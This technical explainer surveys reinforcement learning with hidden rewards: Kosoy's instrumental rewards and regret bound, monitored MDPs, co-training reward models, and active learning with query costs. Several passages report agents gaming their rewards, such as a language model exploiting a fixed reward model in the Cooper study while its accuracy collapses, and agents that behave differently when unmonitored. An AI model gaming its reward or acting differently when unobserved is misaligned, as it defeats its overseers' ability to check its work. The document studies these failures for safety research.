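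The more surprising converse is that for every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1, there is an experiment whose average score equals the reward exactly. The proof starts with rewards that depend on a single step. In that case, the experiment chooses each action with probability proportional to how much that action's predictions can change the reward, which is why acid got three-quarters of the tests. For a reward that depends on n steps, the proof repeats this construction after each observation. A reward that depends on the whole future is the sum of an n-step reward and a series of ever smaller corrections, each depending on more steps than the last. The final experiment measures one of these pieces at random and scales up the score so that the average equals the full reward. The scores always stay between −2 and 2.

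The theorem guarantees that the estimate is unbiased, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose placing gold in the "heavy" bin is worth 1 if gold is heavier and 0 if it isn't, and the robot's scale tips the right way only 80% of the time. The robot can estimate the reward as 4/3 when the scale tips towards gold and −1/3 when it doesn't. If gold is heavier, the average estimate is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1. If silver is heavier, it is 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0. A single estimate never equals the true reward, but the average over 100 weighings will typically be within about 0.07 of it.

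The estimate is also of the reward at the moment the experiment began. Kosoy illustrates this with a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box. The machine works the metal with levers and gets only hints about the results from the sounds in the box. Opening a shutter shows the shape of the metal but makes the tools inside move chaotically and ruin it. The view through the shutter is therefore evidence about the reward the machine had just before it looked. To keep its paperclips, the machine has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned when it did look. The fixed-penalty query of Krueger and colleagues, which reveals the reward at once and doesn't change the world, is a special case.

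### Rewards that depend on the past

Some rewards also depend on what has already happened. Suppose a customer tells the sorting robot on the first day which bin is for heavy balls and never repeats the instruction. The robot can still weigh the balls later, but it can interpret the result only if it remembers the instruction. Kosoy calls rewards of this type *semi-instrumental*. They may depend in any way on the agent's history, as long as they are continuous and affine in the current instrumental state. For each history there is again an experiment that estimates the reward, but an agent that forgets its history may permanently lose the ability to estimate its reward.

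This extra freedom makes it easy to construct, for any policy, a semi-instrumental reward that makes the policy optimal, such as one that equals 1 whenever the agent's last action was the one the policy prescribes. A robot that spins in circles would be perfectly rational under a reward for spinning. Kosoy therefore regards the narrower class, purely instrumental rewards, as a better model of goal-directed behaviour, because they depend only on the state of the world.

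Her regret bound uses a mild form of semi-instrumental reward function. The agent sees the state of an ordinary MDP, and the reward depends on both that state and the instrumental state behind it. Like the sorting robot, the agent still can't see its reward, because the reward in each visible state depends on transition probabilities it doesn't know.

### Posterior sampling with reward experiments

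*Posterior sampling* is a standard way to explore in reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the probability it currently assigns to each. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until the episode ends, then updates its beliefs.

On its own, this doesn't work for the sorting robot. If the robot draws the hypothesis that gold is heavier, the best policy is to sort accordingly and never weigh anything, because under that hypothesis there is nothing to learn. Watching balls drop into bins gives the robot no information about their weight, so its beliefs never change and it keeps sorting the wrong way in half its episodes.

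Kosoy makes two changes, one of which is that between episodes the agent carries out the experiment that estimates its reward. Suppose the scale is right 80% of the time, each experiment is one weighing, and the initial probabilities are equal. The chance that the robot sorts the wrong way is then 50% in the first episode, 32% in the second, 24% in the third and 17% in the fourth, and it keeps falling towards zero.

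The other change is that episodes have random lengths, with each length from 1 to 2L − 1 equally likely, where L is the average. The houseplant robot's best routine alternates between a dry plant and a wet one. If every episode lasted ten steps, the robot could always end with the plant in the same condition and never test the reward in the other. With random lengths, the agent can't avoid testing a state it often visits. When L = 10, each step that an episode reaches has at least a 1 in 19 chance of being its last. So if the agent's reward estimates are accurate where it tests them, they must be reasonably accurate over the whole episode.

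### The regret bound

For this algorithm, with a suitable choice of L, Kosoy proves that as γ approaches 1 the average regret per step is at most a constant times

∛[(τ + t)(m + 1)(v + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))].

The constant is the same for all tasks. Here t is the longest average time the reward experiment can take, over all visible states and environments. The *bias span*, τ, is the most total reward an optimal agent can lose by starting in a bad state instead of a good one, as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9, the houseplant robot loses about 0.53 by starting with a wet plant instead of a dry one, and the loss approaches ½ as γ approaches 1.

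The other two quantities, which Kosoy calls the MB dimension (m) and the RVO dimension (v), describe how varied the candidate reward functions are. The MB dimension measures how quickly the number of distinguishable candidates grows as the agent examines them more finely, and it is zero for a finite list. The RVO dimension is the length of the longest sequence of states in which no state's reward can be inferred from the rewards of earlier states. For gold and silver it is 1, since a single comparison determines the reward. With fifty metals, each heavy or light independently of the rest, it would be 50, and the bound would be nearly three times as high if nothing else changed.

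The cube root comes from a choice of episode length. Each experiment interrupts the agent's work and may leave it in a bad state, so the average loss per step from experiments is about (τ + t)/L. Longer episodes reduce this loss. They also mean fewer experiments and a less accurate reward model, and the loss from acting on the errors grows with the square root of L. Kosoy sets

L = ∛[(τ + t)² / ((m + 1) v (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)))],

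which keeps the two losses about equal. The table gives the resulting episode lengths for a task with τ + t = 10, m = 0 and v = 1. It also compares the factor ∛[(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))] with the corresponding square root, which appears in the bound for rewards the agent can see.

| Discount factor | Factor with a hidden reward | Factor with a visible reward | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
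| 0.999 | 0.190 | 0.083 | 24 steps |
| 0.999999 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 193 steps |

An agent with discount factor γ looks ahead roughly n = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Apart from the logarithm, the bound on the average regret is of order n^(−1/3), so the total over n steps is of order n^(2/3), the rate of the hard class in partial monitoring. When the agent can see the reward, the total is of order n^(1/2), the rate of the easy class. The match with the hard class makes sense because experiments, like queries that carry a penalty, add regret and are useful only for the information they provide.

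The bound describes a limit that may apply only when the agent looks very far ahead. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but Kosoy points out that the proof contains a second term for learning how the world behaves, which shrinks with the square root and does depend on the size of the environment. If this term's multiplier is ten times that of the first, the second term dominates until the agent looks ahead about 17 million steps. In realistic models the number of states can be exponentially large, which would make the second term dominate for even longer.

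Several of the theorem's assumptions would be hard to meet in practice. The designer has to supply both the reward function and an experiment that estimates it, and the experiment's average length must stay below a fixed limit in every environment. The first theorem doesn't guarantee such a limit, since an experiment that is certain to end can still have an infinite average length. Kosoy shows that a limit exists whenever the influence of later predictions on the reward shrinks geometrically, as it does for the tarnishing ball. The regret is an average over the agent's prior, so the theorem gives no guarantee for an environment the prior leaves out. The agent must also be able to calculate the best policy for any hypothesis it draws.

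The bound also requires the states to be visible. The definitions cover POMDPs, but Kosoy left a bound for them to later work. The essay contains full proofs and no simulations. Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* summarised it soon after it appeared and noted the same restriction to MDPs. The newsletter's editor, Rohin Shah, said that he did not know the mathematics behind instrumental states, so his summary isn't an independent check of the proofs.

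### Traps and the agent's own end

The theorem also assumes that τ is finite, which rules out *traps*, mistakes the agent can never recover from. If the houseplant robot smashes the pot and earns nothing from then on, it loses about 5 when γ = 0.9, about 50 when γ = 0.99 and about 500 when γ = 0.999. The loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that explores by trial and error may smash the pot before it learns not to, and a reward experiment could itself be a trap.

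The agent's own destruction is usually a trap too, and it causes another problem for instrumental rewards. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its body. The formalism assumes an endless sequence of observations, so the simplest way to represent the robot's destruction is with a special observation that it receives at every step afterwards. But then all situations after its destruction lead to the same observations, so they are one instrumental state and must have the same reward, whether or not the person survived.

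Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while both it and a person are alive, 0 per step while it is alive and the person is dead, and d per step after its own destruction. No value of d gives sensible behaviour. The robot will sacrifice itself to save the person only if d is above 0, but then, if the person has already died, it earns more by destroying itself for no purpose.

Kosoy considers several solutions. The agent could imagine itself as a ghost that keeps observing the world but can't affect it, so that different outcomes after its end would be different instrumental states. She thinks this is too fragile to rely on. Another is to give up on learning and ask only that the agent do the best it can by its prior. Rewards could then depend on unobservable things, including what happens after the agent's end. She finds this standard too weak, because it guarantees nothing about any particular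 environment, and too strong, because meeting it would take an infeasible amount of computation.

Her preferred option is *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which the agent can hand a decision to an advisor. According to the summary in Alignment Newsletter, Kosoy had proved that such an agent can avoid traps and still learn to act well if the advisor never falls into a trap and always has at least a small chance of taking the best action. She suggests extending this to allow any reward in states after the agent's end, with instrumental rewards before it and a reward experiment that is known to be safe. The advisor's choices would then substitute for evidence that the agent could never collect. If they showed that the agent should shut down, the agent would help shut itself down. Kosoy thought it plausible that someone could prove a regret bound for this combination, but she didn't prove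 one. Shah objected to the original result because both assumptions about the advisor are unrealistic for a human advisor, and that objection applies here as well.

### Moving a reward from one model to another

A designer usually defines a reward over the states of one model of the world. If the agent later adopts a better model, those states may not exist in it. Peter de Blanc studied this problem in 2011 and called it an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. He proposed a way to translate a reward from one model's states to another's.

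Instrumental rewards avoid the translation because every state in every model predicts something about what the agent would observe, so a reward defined on predictions automatically assigns the state a value. If physicists replaced one theory of matter with another, the sorting robot could keep using its scale. The designer instead faces the difficulty of specifying a reward for every possible pattern of predictions, including patterns that don't occur in the original model.

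In the example with two destructive tests, many rewards can fit the designer's original model. Suppose the model contains only balls that pass both tests, worth 1, and balls that fail both, worth 0. Any reward of the form αx + (1 − α)y, with α between 0 and 1, agrees with this model. A ball that would pass in acid but not in the furnace is then worth α, which the model does not determine. A model with more states may instead rule out every extension, as it would for the designer who wanted to reward agreement between the tests.

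Kosoy discusses two ways to choose. The first is to take the extension that varies least. She expects this to leave ties, and it does here, because every α between 0 and 1 does equally well under the natural measure of variation. The second is to prefer the reward whose experiment has the shortest computer program. That would probably favour a single test over mixing the two in some complicated proportion, but it gives no good reason to choose acid over the furnace. She also didn't know whether de Blanc's method always produces an instrumental reward, and saw no reason why it should.

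*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) examines a related question, in which a person judges an AI's behaviour using concepts that differ from those in the designer's model: when is a model of the person's beliefs good enough to infer what they want? It proves that an inexact model is enough if a linear translation maps the model's features to the person's and is compatible with the person's beliefs. This result concerns what people believe rather than what an experiment would reveal, but in both cases the translation has to preserve mixtures.

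### Weaker assumptions

Kosoy's later work relaxes some of the assumptions behind the bound. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 14), she describes *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. An extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, also covers agents whose goals depend on hidden features of the world, though Kosoy has said it is unclear whether this extension is a reasonable description of humans.

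She has also suggested a way to handle rewards that no experiment by the agent could reveal. An AI system working for a user could measure its regret against an agent that has all of the user's knowledge, instead of one that knows everything. In the left-and-right example, if the user doesn't know which action is good either, the comparison agent also has an expected return of 5, so the regret is zero. If the user does know, the comparison agent gets 9.5, and the system falls 4.5 short unless it can get the answer from the user.

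## Fitting the reward model while the policy learns

After a designer defines the reward, the agent still has to estimate it. It usually can't finish this before it starts learning to act, because its behaviour affects which rewards it sees. So it learns a reward model and a policy at the same time, and mistakes in either affect the other.

### The monitored MDP in full

Before we can say what an agent should do with a blank, we need to specify precisely when blanks occur. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a *monitored MDP*, or Mon-MDP, which combines an *environment* and a *monitor*. The environment is an ordinary MDP with states sᵉ, actions aᵉ and rewards rᵉ. The monitor has its own states sᵐ, actions aᵐ and rewards rᵐ.

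For the houseplant robot, the environment is the MDP described earlier. The monitor state might be whether the owner is at home, and the monitor actions might be to call her over or not. At each step the robot sees both states and picks one action of each kind. The monitor has no effect on the plant, but the next monitor state can depend on both states and both actions. For example, if the robot spills water on the floor, the owner may leave to get a mop.

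The *monitor function* M takes the true reward, the monitor state and the monitor action, and determines what the agent sees, r̂ᵉ. This is either a number or the symbol ⊥, which stands for a blank. With a truthful monitor, r̂ᵉ is always either rᵉ or ⊥. The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹(rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ),

which contains the true reward and not the displayed one. Suppose calling the owner has a monitor reward of −0.2. If the robot waters a dry plant and calls her to watch, it sees +1 and earns 0.8. If it doesn't call her, it sees ⊥ and earns 1. Monitor rewards don't have to be negative, though they often represent the expense of observing.

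As in the absent supervisor case, the robot applies what it learns about watering while the owner is home to times when she is out. Parisi and colleagues contrast this with treating the owner's reaction as a delayed reward, where she reprimands the robot on her return for spilling water while she was out. If the floor dries before she gets back, she doesn't reprimand the robot, and it learns that spilling water is fine when it is alone.

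### The joint loop

The agent repeats the following steps:

1. It observes both states and chooses both actions with its current policy, sometimes choosing at random in order to explore.
2. It stores the states, the actions, the monitor's reward, the next states, and either the reward it saw or a blank.
3. If it saw a reward, it refits the reward model.
4. It updates the policy, using the model's estimate as the environment reward.

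If the reward model is a table R of averages, the agent adds (r̂ᵉ − R)/N to an entry when it sees that reward for the Nth time. It can learn the policy by *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps a second table, Q. Each entry of Q estimates the return from taking an action in a state and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent sets

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[R(sᵉ, aᵉ) + rᵐ + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

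where s and a combine the environment and monitor parts, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. Ordinary Q-learning has the observed reward in place of R.

Suppose the robot waters a dry plant while the owner is out. Its reward model estimates a reward of 1 for this action, its Q entry is 2, the best Q entry in the next state is 3, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The term in square brackets is 1 + 0 + 2.7 = 3.7, so the Q entry rises to 2.85, even though the robot saw no reward. It is better to record the hidden reward as blank than to store the model's current estimate, because the agent can then reuse the step later with a newer estimate.

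### Three ways to treat a blank

Suppose the robot waters a dry plant 100 times, the true reward is always 1, and the owner sees five of the waterings.

| Treatment of blanks | Estimated reward | Steps that inform the agent about transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Average only the visible rewards | 1 | 100 |
| Skip every step with a blank | 1 | 5 |

If some other action always shows a reward of 0.1, an agent that counts blanks as zeros will prefer it and lose 0.9 in reward each time. Skipping the blanks gives the right reward but throws away 95 examples of what watering does to the plant. If watering wets the soil 80% of the time, an estimate from 100 tries is typically off by 4 percentage points, and one from five tries by 18.

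Counting blanks as zeros can also hide penalties. Parisi and colleagues describe an agent that moves between three places, A, B and C, and can choose whether to see its reward, with no penalty for looking. A round trip between A and B has rewards of −10 and +2, and a round trip between B and C has rewards of −1 and +1, so the agent should keep moving between B and C. But if it treats blanks as zeros, it can choose to look only on the +2 move, and the trip between A and B then appears to total +2 instead of −8.

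In the same example, an untruthful monitor might clip every reward to between −1 and 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning. Both round trips would then appear to earn 0, and even an agent that always looks couldn't tell them apart.

### Five agents on a small grid

Parisi and colleagues tested five versions of Q-learning on a grid of nine cells. The agent starts in a corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Each episode ends at the goal or after 50 steps. In the Simple task, the agent can ask to see its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. The Penalty task adds cells with a reward of −10. In the Button task, the agent switches monitoring on or off by pressing a button on the grid, and it loses 0.2 at every step while monitoring is on.

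The table gives the tasks in which each version learned an optimal policy. The results were the same in all 100 runs.

| Version | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count blanks as 0 | No | No | No |
| Skip updates when the reward is blank | No | No | No |
| Learn the two rewards' values separately and maximise their sum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learn them separately and choose the environment action first | Yes | Yes | No |
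| Use a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent that counted hidden rewards as zeros asked to see only positive rewards and walked through the penalty cells unmonitored. The agent that skipped hidden rewards learned only from monitored steps, so it asked for monitoring at every step. In the Button task, it behaved randomly whenever monitoring was off because it had never updated in that condition.

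Learning separate values for the environment and monitor rewards failed for a less obvious reason. With monitoring on in the starting corner of the Button task, the environment values were highest for going down, along the safe path. The monitor values were highest for going right, through the penalty cells, because that was the quickest way to end the episode and stop the negative reward for monitoring. The sum of the two was highest for walking into the wall, because each set of values was calculated as if the agent would afterwards follow the best plan for that reward alone, and no single plan was best for both. Choosing the environment action first avoided the wall, but the agent then never made the detour to switch monitoring off.

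The agent with the reward model solved all three tasks, but more slowly than an agent that always saw its reward. When the rewards were noisy, the agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast. Both agents explored by occasionally acting at random, which is a poor way to find hidden rewards.

### When the averages converge

Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a table of average rewards converges to an optimal policy in any Mon-MDP with finitely many states and actions. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other, that the reward for each environment state and action is visible in some situation, and that the monitor is truthful. The agent must also keep trying every action forever while making random choices less and less often, and its learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace.

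The agent then sees every reward infinitely often, so its averages approach the true expected rewards and the algorithm approaches ordinary Q-learning.

If rewards are random, however, the averages can be biased unless the chance of seeing a reward is independent of its value, given the state and action. The monitor function takes the true reward as an input, so even a truthful monitor can show some values more often than others. Suppose watering a certain plant is equally likely to earn +1 or −1, and the owner comments only when she is pleased. Every reward the robot sees is real, but the robot's average converges to +1 instead of 0.

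Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process*, make this assumption explicit for records in which individual steps lack a reward. They study *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from existing records without acting. Their method fits the reward model to the steps with a visible reward and learns the transitions from every step. Suppose n records contain rewards and N more contain only transitions. Apart from constants and logarithms, the return that the learned policy gives up is at most

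H√(dᵣ/n) + H²(dᵣ + dₚ)/√(n + N),

where H is the number of steps in a record, and dᵣ and dₚ are the numbers of features that describe rewards and transitions. If n = 1,000 and N = 9,000, the extra records make the second term about three times smaller but leave the first unchanged. Unlabelled experience helps the agent predict where its actions lead, but it can't replace missing information about the reward.

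Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the records of 4,295 people with multiple sclerosis, with a reward based on a disability score. Even among patients with at least one score, 37% to 44% had none in any given six-month period. A policy learned from all transitions had an estimated average score of 2.12, compared with 2.30 when the method discarded transitions without a reward. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and lower is better. These estimates come from past records, not a trial, and they evaluate each period separately. They also depend on the assumption about missing scores, which would fail if doctors were more likely to measure patients who had worsened in ways the records didn't capture.

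### How the two learners disturb each other

Q-learning's target shifts as the reward model is refitted, whereas it would stay fixed with an accurate table of rewards. Even a small change in the model can completely change the best policy. For example, the houseplant robot should water only if the reward for waiting beside a dry plant is below about 0.53. If a refit raises the estimate of that reward from 0.50 to 0.55, the best policy under the model changes from regular watering to none, and the robot stops collecting data about wet plants.

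When the policy changes, it may also visit states where the reward model has little data. Suppose the model's estimate is off by 1 in a state that makes up 1% of its data and exact everywhere else. Its average error is 0.01, but if γ = 0.9 and a new policy stays in that state forever, its estimate of the policy's return is off by 10.

A reward model with a small error everywhere is much safer than one with only a small average error. If every estimate is within ε of the true reward, the estimated return of any policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ). The policy that is best under the model therefore has a true return at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best possible. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2.

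Optimisation also tends to favour actions whose rewards the model overestimates. Suppose 100 actions all have a true reward of 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will average about 1.25, and the agent will choose that action because of the error. Trying the action corrects the estimate if the agent can see the reward, but if the reward is hidden, the agent can keep choosing the action indefinitely. Underestimates can persist even when rewards are visible, because the agent avoids the actions that would correct them.

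### Updating the reward model during training

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of what can go wrong when a reward model is trained only on early data. They trained a reward predictor on comparisons between pieces of behaviour, which they normally collected throughout training, but in one test they collected all of them at the start. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the volleys went on for a very long time. The agent had moved into situations that the early data didn't cover, and the predictor captured only part of the true reward.

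A reward model that trains alongside the policy can hinder the policy's learning, because the model's early estimates are poor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) study agents rewarded by such a model in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, an agent moves a small window over a cluttered image while a classifier learns to recognise the digit in it. The agent's reward depends on the classifier's confidence in the right answer. At first the classifier can't recognise digits, so the rewards are mostly noise. The agent therefore doesn't learn where to look, and the classifier gets few useful views to learn from.

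To measure how much an unfinished classifier hurts the agent's learning, Li and colleagues trained an agent with rewards from a classifier that had already finished learning. The agent learned faster and became more accurate. They then looked for a reward formula that would let an agent learn nearly as well from an unfinished classifier. A common choice is log(q/p), where q is the classifier's probability for the right digit and p is the probability of guessing it. They propose max(q − p, 0) instead.

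With ten digits, p = 0.1. Suppose a view contains no information, so an ideal classifier would answer 0.1, but the real classifier's answer q is 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability. The difference q − p then averages 0, while log(q/p) averages −0.14, which penalises the agent for noise in the classifier. The two possible values of log(q/p) differ by 48% of the range from an uninformative view to a certain answer, compared with 11% for q − p. Replacing negative values of q − p with zero halves the gap between its two values but adds an upward bias of 0.025.

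In *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, the logarithmic reward, the proposed reward and a simple reward for correct answers all worked about equally well with a fully trained classifier. When the classifier was still learning, the proposed reward came closest to matching those results. The analysis assumes that the classifier's errors average to zero, which was roughly true in the experiment except at the very start. This assumption wouldn't hold for errors that a policy had learned to exploit.

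### Training language models and their reward models together

Exploiting errors in a reward model to get a higher score is one form of *reward hacking*. Hong, Yan and colleagues (*Cooper*, 2025) studied it with two small language models learning to solve mathematics problems. Their reward model takes a question, a reference answer and the language model's solution, and estimates whether the solution is correct. When they kept the reward model fixed, the policy's average reward eventually jumped to nearly 1, while its accuracy on test problems collapsed.

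The Cooper method updates both the policy and the reward model at every training step. The policy writes 16 solutions to each question and learns from the reward model's scores. A rule-based checker then picks a correct solution, and another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model learns to score the correct version higher than the altered one.

The checker makes this possible because it is rarely wrong when it accepts a solution. In a test, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted (96%) were correct, so the solutions it accepts are good positive examples. However, it accepted only 63% of all the correct solutions and missed the rest, often because it couldn't extract the answer.

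The table gives the average accuracy of one of the language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on five sets of problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 42.7% |

Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but it was only half a percentage point better than using the checker alone. Cooper therefore doesn't show that co-training can work without a reliable source of true rewards. Hong and colleagues note that the method depends on checking tools that many tasks lack. Before training began, the fixed reward model was 89% accurate on a standard test of other models' solutions, but this didn't predict how accurately it would score solutions from a policy trained to maximize its reward.

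### From visible rewards to hidden ones

Unlike a table, a neural network can estimate a reward the agent has never seen, because it gives similar estimates for similar inputs. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a plant-watering robot on a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants. The task has more than 10¹⁸ states, so a table would be impractical anyway. They trained two networks at the same time, a reward model and a Q-network that used the model's estimates.

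In the first task, the robot could ask to see its reward, but each request carried a penalty of 0.2. With the reward model, it soon stopped asking. When it counted hidden rewards as zeros, it asked at every step, and when it skipped them, it asked whenever it watered. The two rules had roughly the opposite effects in the nine-cell grid, but in both experiments they left the agent incurring penalties for information it no longer needed.

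In another task, the robot could see its reward only in the left half of a room. It still learned to water plants properly in both halves and collected nearly as much reward on the right as on the left. This Mon-MDP is formally unsolvable, because the robot would see the same feedback if watering plants on the right were harmful. The robot succeeded because its network tended to treat similar plants alike, which acted as an extra assumption about the reward that was correct in this room.

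Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus earned −1, but the robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though its input represented them differently. The researchers call this *overgeneralisation*. The robot couldn't learn from the mistake because it never saw the penalty.

Training many reward models and acting cautiously where they disagree can reduce such mistakes. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 from different random starting points. Their method repeatedly draws N of them and improves the policy's average result under the k models that rate it worst. Suppose ten models predict the reward for watering an unfamiliar plant, six predicting +1 and four predicting −1. An ordinary agent would water it because the average is +0.2, but a cautious agent with N = 10 and k = 5 would not, because the average of the worst five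 is −0.6.

They tested this in a garden where the robot could learn about ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half but met unfamiliar plants only in the unmonitored half. With a single reward model, the robot watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants in the monitored half. This may be because the type's code was the exact opposite of the cactus code. The cautious agents watered that type about a fifth as often and watered ordinary plants somewhat more. Using only the worst model out of ten made little further difference for the unfamiliar type.

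The test measured how often the agents watered, not whether the unfamiliar plants needed water. If the plants had needed it, caution would have lost reward. The method also can't detect a mistake shared by all 500 models, which could happen because they learned from the same data.

### The reward model as an outer optimisation problem

We can also write the joint loop as two nested optimisation problems. If φ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward model, the outer problem is to

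minimise over φ: E[loss(φ, τ)], with τ drawn from π_φ,

where τ is a trajectory, or record of behaviour, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the feedback on it. The inner problem is to find π_φ, the policy with the highest expected return under the reward model. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) describes learning from human comparisons in this form. People compare pairs of trajectories from the policy that is optimal for the current reward model.

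Changing φ affects the loss by changing both the model's predictions for a given trajectory and which trajectories the policy produces. The ordinary loop accounts only for the first effect, because it treats the stored data as fixed whenever it refits the model. Two-level methods try to account for both. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) does this by replacing the requirement that the policy be optimal with a penalty for falling short. "RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

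A low loss doesn't guarantee a good policy, however. Suppose room A has a reward of 0.5 and room B has a reward of 1, but the model's estimates are 0.5 and 0.2. The best policy under the model always chooses A. All the data then come from A, where the model is exactly right, so the loss is zero and training doesn't correct the estimate for B. The agent gets 0.5 less reward at every step than it would by choosing B. If the policy chose B 5% of the time, the expected squared error would be 0.05 × 0.8² = 0.032, and training could reduce it by correcting that estimate. This is one reason to use a *softmax* policy, which gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimated rewards.

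The convergence results for two-level methods rely on strong assumptions. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) proves convergence to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but it assumes that the policy's training loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point), which is generally untrue of neural networks. Other results replace this assumption with different ones, such as smoothness conditions and softmax policies, according to an overview in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026). The overview also notes that most analyses leave out constraints on the policy, such as a limit on how much water a robot may use.

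*On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* (2024) addresses the shift in data between reward learning and policy learning. It proves that the number of samples needed to get within ε of the goal grows like ε^(−7/2), so halving the error takes about 11 times as many samples. Guarantees like these assume the learner can get feedback on the trajectories its policy produces, so they don't apply to a robot whose policy has moved to a room where every reward is hidden.

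### Signs of failure and how to check them

If the reward model's estimate of the policy's reward keeps rising, the policy may be improving or it may be exploiting the model's errors. The designer can check by taking a random sample of steps from the current policy and obtaining the true reward for each. Suppose the model predicts an average of 0.95 on 100 steps, and the true rewards, each 0 or 1, average 0.60. Chance would typically move the true average by only about 0.05, so the model is overestimating. Old test data can't replace the fresh sample, as *Cooper* showed with a fixed reward model.

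Another warning sign is a policy that spends much of its time in states with few visible rewards. If the reward model is a table, the designer can count how many of the policy's recent steps used an entry based on, for example, fewer than ten rewards. If it is a neural network, the designer can compare several reward models on those steps, though they may agree and still be wrong. For an unfamiliar kind of object, such as the first cactus, the designer needs at least a few true rewards.

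If the policy changes sharply after each refit, the designer can freeze the reward model and continue training the policy. If the policy stabilizes, the changing reward model was probably the cause, and refitting less often or in smaller steps may help. If it remains unstable, the problem is more likely to be in the policy learner. If a better reward model exists, the designer can substitute it, as Li and colleagues did, to measure how much the current model's errors reduce performance.

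An agent that mishandles hidden rewards often behaves differently when the monitor is on than when it is off. The designer can test for this by placing the agent in the same environment state under both conditions. If the agent avoids a penalty cell only when it can see the reward, it is probably treating hidden rewards as zeros. To check whether the monitor shows some rewards more often than others, the designer can compare the rewards it normally shows with true rewards from randomly chosen steps, for the same states and actions.

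Finding rare errors takes larger samples. A mistake that affects 1% of the policy's steps has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 random checks and a 95% chance in about 300.

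## Deciding when a look at the reward is worth its price

Training and checking a reward model both require true rewards, which can be expensive. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a hypothetical medical trial in which two treatments are cheap but a doctor's evaluation costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but a standard learning algorithm doesn't take this cost into account.

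In *active reinforcement learning*, the agent decides at each step whether to incur a *query cost*, c, to see the reward. Krueger and colleagues, who presented the problem at a workshop in 2016, assume that c is fixed, that answers are immediate, and that the agent can ask only about its current action. Some later methods drop these assumptions.

### Regret with a query cost

In a bandit with n rounds, the regret is

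Regretₙ = E[Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent looks at the reward and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two arms pay 0.7 and 0.5 on average, c = 2 and n = 1,000. An agent looks at each arm ten times and then correctly settles on the better one. It loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 by pulling the worse arm and 20 × 2 = 40 in query costs, so its regret is 42. An agent that picked one arm at random and never looked would have an expected regret of 100.

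If the query cost c is 0, this is an ordinary bandit. The agent can always look, and its only losses come from pulling poor arms, so it should favour promising arms even while it is learning. If c is much larger than the gaps between the arms, the reward lost by pulling a poor arm is small compared with c, so the agent should use each look to learn as much as possible about which arm is best, even if that means pulling a poor one. If c is larger still, the agent may do best to trust its prior and never look. Krueger and colleagues point out that avoiding poor arms conflicts with identifying the best one, because an agent that rarely pulls poor arms learns little about them. With a moderate query cost, the agent has to balance the two.

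### Why common exploration rules don't help

In principle, an agent could find the best plan by considering every set of results it might see. For K arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, the number of cases grows like n^(2K), where n is the number of rounds. That is about 2.6 million cases for two arms and 40 rounds, and 10⁴⁸ for six arms and 10,000 rounds.

A simpler rule is to calculate the value of one more look and stop when it falls below c. With this rule, the agent usually stops too early. Suppose the agent knows that one arm gives an average reward of 0.7. The other arm gives 0 or 1 each time, and the agent considers every average between 0 and 1 equally likely, so it estimates the average at 0.5. If it looks once and sees a 1, the estimate rises to 0.67, which is still below 0.7. One look can't change the agent's choice, so the calculated value of looking is zero and the agent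 never looks.

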